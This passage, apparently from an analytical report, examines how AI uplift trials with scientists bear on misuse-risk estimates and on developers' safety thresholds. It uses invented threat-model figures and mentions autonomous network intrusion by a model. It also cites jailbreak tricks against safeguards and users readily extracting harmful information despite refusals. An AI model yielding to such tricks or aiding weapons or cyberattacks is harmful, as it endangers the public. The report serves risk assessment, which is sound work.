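| OpenAI, 2024: written threat tasks | 25 biologists | 25 biologists | Small gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, April 2026: virology protocol | 12 biologists | 6 biologists | Better with AI |
| Anthropic, June 2026: chemistry | 7 chemists | 3 chemists | Better with AI |
| Anthropic, June 2026: crop protection | 6 biologists | None | Generalists took the top two places |
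| Anthropic, September 2026: crop protection | 5 biologists | None | Specialists slightly ahead |

None of these trials found that AI made trained scientists perform worse on average. But their designs would have missed the kind of harm that METR found among developers, who slowed down most on tasks they had often done before. For its controlled trials, Anthropic chose biologists and chemists who were new to the task, and it gave AI to all the plant-disease specialists. So no comparison in the table shows how specialists perform with and without AI on the work they know best.

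Anthropic's protocol trial also gave everyone the same 16 hours and graded what they produced. Any slowdown from AI would have lowered a biologist's grade only if it left them too little time to write a good protocol.

All five exercises took place on paper. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI on cell culture varied with earlier experience in biology, and found no sign that it did (p = 0.27). But no one in their trial had spent more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work. None of the trials tested security professionals either, so they can't show how AI changes what a skilled hacker can do.

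## What an expert slowdown implies for estimates of misuse risk

A larger trial might find that AI makes specialists slower or worse at a dangerous task they know well. That would be reassuring about those specialists, but the tool could still raise overall risk by helping other people. To weigh the two effects, analysts need a misuse threat model, an explicit account of who might use AI to cause harm, by what steps, and how much AI changes their chance of success.

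### Adding up the groups of attackers

A simple threat model divides would-be attackers into groups and adds up how AI changes the expected harm from each:

$$\Delta H = \sum_g N_g\,(p_{g1} - p_{g0})\,h_g.$$

For group $g$, $N_g$ is the number of attempts, $p_{g0}$ and $p_{g1}$ are the chances of success without and with AI, and $h_g$ is the average harm a success would do.

| Group | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Change in expected successes |
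|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | +2.0 |
| Experts | 10 | 20% | 16% | −0.4 |

*Invented figures.*

AI makes the experts noticeably worse, but total expected successes still rise from 3.0 to 4.6. If a successful expert would do five times as much harm as a successful novice, the added harm from novices and the reduced harm from experts cancel out. If the ratio is higher, AI lowers the expected harm. Uplift trials don't measure this ratio, so they can't show whether AI raises or lowers expected harm overall.

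AI can even lower the average success rate in a trial when it would increase the number of successful attacks outside the trial. With equal numbers of these novices and experts, for example, the average would fall from about 10% to 8%.

The chances of success are also very hard to measure. A trial would need about 16,000 novices to reliably detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and about 2,900 experts to detect the fall from 20% to 16%. Analysts have to infer the chances of success from trials of individual steps and from expert judgment.

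The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes only the most notable cases Anthropic found, so it can't show how many people tried.

The risk model uses an attacker's chance of success, not the time taken, so a slowdown has to be converted into a change in that chance. The delay itself may not matter to an attacker with no deadline, but it gives the police longer to discover the project. Suppose the risk of discovery is 1% a week. If AI made a 50-week project take 19% longer, the chance of finishing undetected would fall from 61% to 55%.

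### Whether experts would keep using the tool

The experts' loss of 0.4 lasts only as long as they keep using the tool in the same way. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions.

| What happens | Change among experts | Total with novices |
|---|---|---|
| All ten keep using the tool | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| All ten notice the harm and drop it | 0 | +2.0 |
| Only the experts it harms drop it | +0.3 | +2.3 |
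| False confidence leads five more experts to try | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| A newer model raises the experts' chance to 24% | +0.4 | +2.4 |

*Changes in expected successes, using the same invented figures.*

The best argument for reassurance is that experts may not notice when AI hinders them, and so may keep using it. METR's developers didn't notice, and most kept using the AI tool afterwards. But failed experiments may give a would-be attacker clearer feedback, as they probably did for the novices in Hong and colleagues' study, who lost confidence in AI.

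Each expert can also choose whether to use AI. Suppose the 16% average comes from seven experts whose chance of success falls from 20% to 10% with AI and three whose chance rises from 20% to 30%. If the seven stop using AI and the three keep it, the group can expect 2.3 successes, compared with 2.0 if nobody used it. A trial that assigned AI to all ten would find an average loss, even though the same experts could gain if they were free to choose. To do so, they would need to judge correctly whether AI helps them, which METR's developers could do only roughly.

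False confidence could reduce harm by wasting attackers' effort. A group that trusts an unworkable plan may spend its money and a year of work on it, when some of its members might otherwise have succeeded with a simpler attack. But false confidence can also persuade people to attempt a task they would have thought was beyond them. In the example, three extra experts would more than cancel the loss, since 13 attempts with a 16% chance of success each give 2.08 expected successes.

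### Gains that could outweigh the loss

A negative result with one model may reverse with a newer one, as the change between METR's two developer trials suggests. An attacker who does badly with this year's model can try again with next year's. Some attackers also use models other than the newest. Anthropic's report describes misuse of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class, and in that case someone illicitly trained another model on Claude's output. An assessment therefore needs results for both the latest model and the models people are likely to misuse.

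Attackers may also learn to use a model better than trial participants do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its developer puts into testing them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the novices often scored lower than the models did alone, so they had a lot of room to improve.

A loss on one step of an attack can matter less than a gain on another. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of completing a step in their own field, a 25% chance of completing a step outside it, and a 90% chance of completing everything else. Their chance of completing the whole attack is about 20%. If AI lowers the first figure to 81% but raises the second to 40%, the overall chance rises to about 29%. A trial that tested only the step in the expert's own field would find negative uplift, even though AI had made the attack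 more likely to succeed.

This pattern is plausible because METR's developers slowed down most on familiar work, while an attack probably requires skills from several fields. It would not apply to a team that already had a specialist for every step, where the harm AI does to each specialist's work could add up.

### How safety policies treat novices and experts

AI developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) have separate biological and chemical thresholds for helping novices and for more advanced threats. Google's framework, which also covers Google DeepMind's models, refers to attackers' resources instead of their skill.

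| Policy | Threshold for less capable attackers | Threshold for more advanced threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Replaces the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without people |
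| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The company still applied the existing cybersecurity thresholds in September.

Evidence that AI slows experts has almost no bearing on the novice thresholds. Evidence that it fails to help novices is relevant, but it has to be strong. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. A trial that finds no significant benefit can't confidently rule that out if its confidence interval includes a large benefit, as it did in the eight-week laboratory trial. The brokerage Webull reports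 that Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people who seek such weapons, but hasn't concluded that they can replace the experts needed for novel ones.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model can replace experts, not whether it helps them. The relevant team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, but lack the world-leading specialist it needs, of whom there are only a few hundred. A model could cross this threshold and still slow those specialists down. If its advice were as good as their own, they would lose time reading it and gain little, while a team without a specialist could gain a great deal.

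A more relevant test would compare a team that has the model but no specialist with a team that has a specialist but no recent AI. If the first team did much worse on the whole task, that would be evidence that the model can't yet replace the specialist. Anthropic's crop-protection exercises came close to this design, but every team had the model.

An expert slowdown would have mattered more under an earlier version of the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold, absent from the current list, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). Such programmes already employ trained scientists, so a trial showing that a model made such scientists worse at their work would have been evidence that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

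Small samples make any conclusion about experts uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but MCNAIR notes that this finding may rest on fewer than ten experts. If a model decisively helped none of nine randomly chosen experts, it could still decisively help up to 28% of similar experts (at 95% confidence). With three experts, the limit is 63%.

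An average slowdown is also weak evidence about OpenAI's higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can enable an expert to develop a novel threat. Suppose ten experts attempt a safe task about as hard as developing such a threat. AI makes eight of them slower but lets two finish work they could not have done alone. The group could easily be slower on average, but the two successes would be evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. A trial that provided evidence against this would have to show that even the experts who gained most fell well short of completing the task.

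Google's threshold is the closest of the three to the attacker-group model because it depends on additional expected harm. A measured loss among experts could count as a negative number in that calculation, but only if the experts had low or medium resources. A trained virologist working alone with little money would fit that description as well as a novice, but a specialist in a large state laboratory probably wouldn't. Trials usually report participants' skill, but assessors would also need to know what equipment, money and help they had.

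Whether a model appears to increase misuse risk also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's novice threshold compares a model with tools available in 2021, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold with the best AI of 2023, and Google's with a world without generative AI. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time with tools from 2021, 30% with last year's model and 27% with a new one. A trial comparing the two models would find that the new one made people worse, even though it nearly tripled their success rate compared with 2021 tools.

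### When a model can act alone

Human uplift matters less if a model can do the whole job by itself. An expert whose chance of success falls from 20% to 16% when working with a model could instead hand it the whole task. If the model succeeds 30% of the time alone, the expert's chance rises to 30%. A novice who can give the same instruction has the same chance, so the number of capable attackers depends less on skill and more on access to the model.

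OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first model to reach this level. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two versions of Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A trial showing that Astra slowed down skilled hackers would do little to offset this evidence, because an attacker wouldn't need to be a skilled hacker.

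Safeguards then become the main obstacle. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests that used tricks to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A person can try many times, so the refusal rate doesn't measure the share of attackers Astra would stop, though OpenAI also monitors accounts for abuse. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm despite the models' safeguards.

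People still matter where an attack requires physical work. A model can't handle laboratory samples unless someone connects it to suitable equipment, so human uplift remains more important in biology than in cybersecurity. Even in cybersecurity, an expert may be better at choosing targets or getting around a model's safeguards.

### Slower or less accurate defenders

Even when AI doesn't help attackers, it can raise the risk of successful attacks by making the people who stop them worse at their jobs. Suppose ten attacks a year would succeed if nobody intervened, and security staff stop nine of them. If the staff start relying on an AI tool that misses some kinds of attack, they might stop only eight. Their success rate would fall from 90% to 80%, but the number of successful attacks would double from one a year to two.

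In the attacker-group model, this adds another factor. Expected harm from each group becomes

$$N_g\,p_g\,m_g\,h_g,$$

where $p_g$ is now the chance of success if nobody intervenes and $m_g$ is the share of those attacks that defenders fail to stop. If defenders get worse, $m_g$ rises and makes every group more dangerous, including experts who never use AI.

The first patients in a deliberate outbreak might have a disease that their doctors had never seen. A diagnostic tool would be more likely to miss such a disease than a common one, and doctors who trusted the tool might stop looking. Mammogram readers made this kind of mistake when software failed to mark a cancer. If long use of AI also erodes doctors' unaided skill, which the colonoscopy studies leave uncertain, doctors would be less able to catch what the tool misses.

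AI help can also make people worse at reviewing software or AI systems. When Shi and colleagues gave people AI help to judge an AI agent's plans, the people approved more of the unsafe ones. A reviewer who approves a dangerous change to a computer system can create an opening for an attacker without anyone noticing. Slower reviews can also do harm, because a known flaw stays open until someone approves the fix.

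Negative uplift may last longer among defenders than among attackers, because defenders may find it harder to abandon a tool that doesn't work. An attacker can stop using it the same day, but a nurse or security analyst may have to use whatever their employer bought, and the employer may not measure whether it helps.

Safeguards against misuse can also slow defenders down. OpenAI warned that safety checks on Astra might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first and expand access later. The delay may well be worthwhile, since it also keeps a dangerous tool from many attackers. But attackers who use a different model don't face these checks, so an assessment should count the burden on defenders as well as the protection.

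AI can also improve defenders' work, as it improved cancer screening in the Swedish trial. Google does not recommend its highest levels of protection against theft for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, because automated defence and other changes in society could limit the damage. This reasoning would be weaker if trials found that AI tools made security staff slower or less accurate.

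### Using a negative result in a risk assessment

A risk assessment should state which model a negative result applies to, when people used it, what they did with it, and how skilled and well resourced they were. An entry for an invented trial might read:

In March 2026, 40 virologists took 15% longer (5% to 26%) to plan an experiment in their own speciality when they could use Model X without safeguards. The trial did not test novices, laboratory work or work outside the virologists' speciality. This result has not led us to lower our estimate of misuse risk.

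The slowdown result should be applied cautiously because it covers only one group and one step. It gives no reason to lower the risk estimate for novices, or for virologists who need help with an unfamiliar part of the work. It also becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and each report may cover models that did not exist when the trial took place. Assessors should repeat the test with the new models before relying on the old result.

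A cautious assessor would count the experts' loss as zero in the main estimate, because experts can stop using the tool. In the original example, this gives an increase of 2.0 expected successes. The assessor can then report that the increase would be 1.6 if all the experts kept using the tool, and explain why they might.

Assessors should not subtract experts' losses from novices' gains unless they use a threat model that states how many people are in each group, how much harm they could do and how they would respond to a bad tool. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, subtraction would be a mistake even with such a model, because an AI system that helps novices enough crosses the novice threshold however badly experts do with it.

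Where a policy depends on total harm, as Google's does, the assessor should include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose a successful expert would do ten times as much harm as a successful novice. The experts' loss of 0.4 successes is then equivalent to losing 4 novice successes, and AI appears to reduce total harm by the equivalent of 2 novice attacks. But if the confidence interval for the experts runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 4, the change in total harm could be anywhere from a reduction equivalent to 10 novice attacks to an increase equivalent to 6, even if the figures for novices are exactly right.
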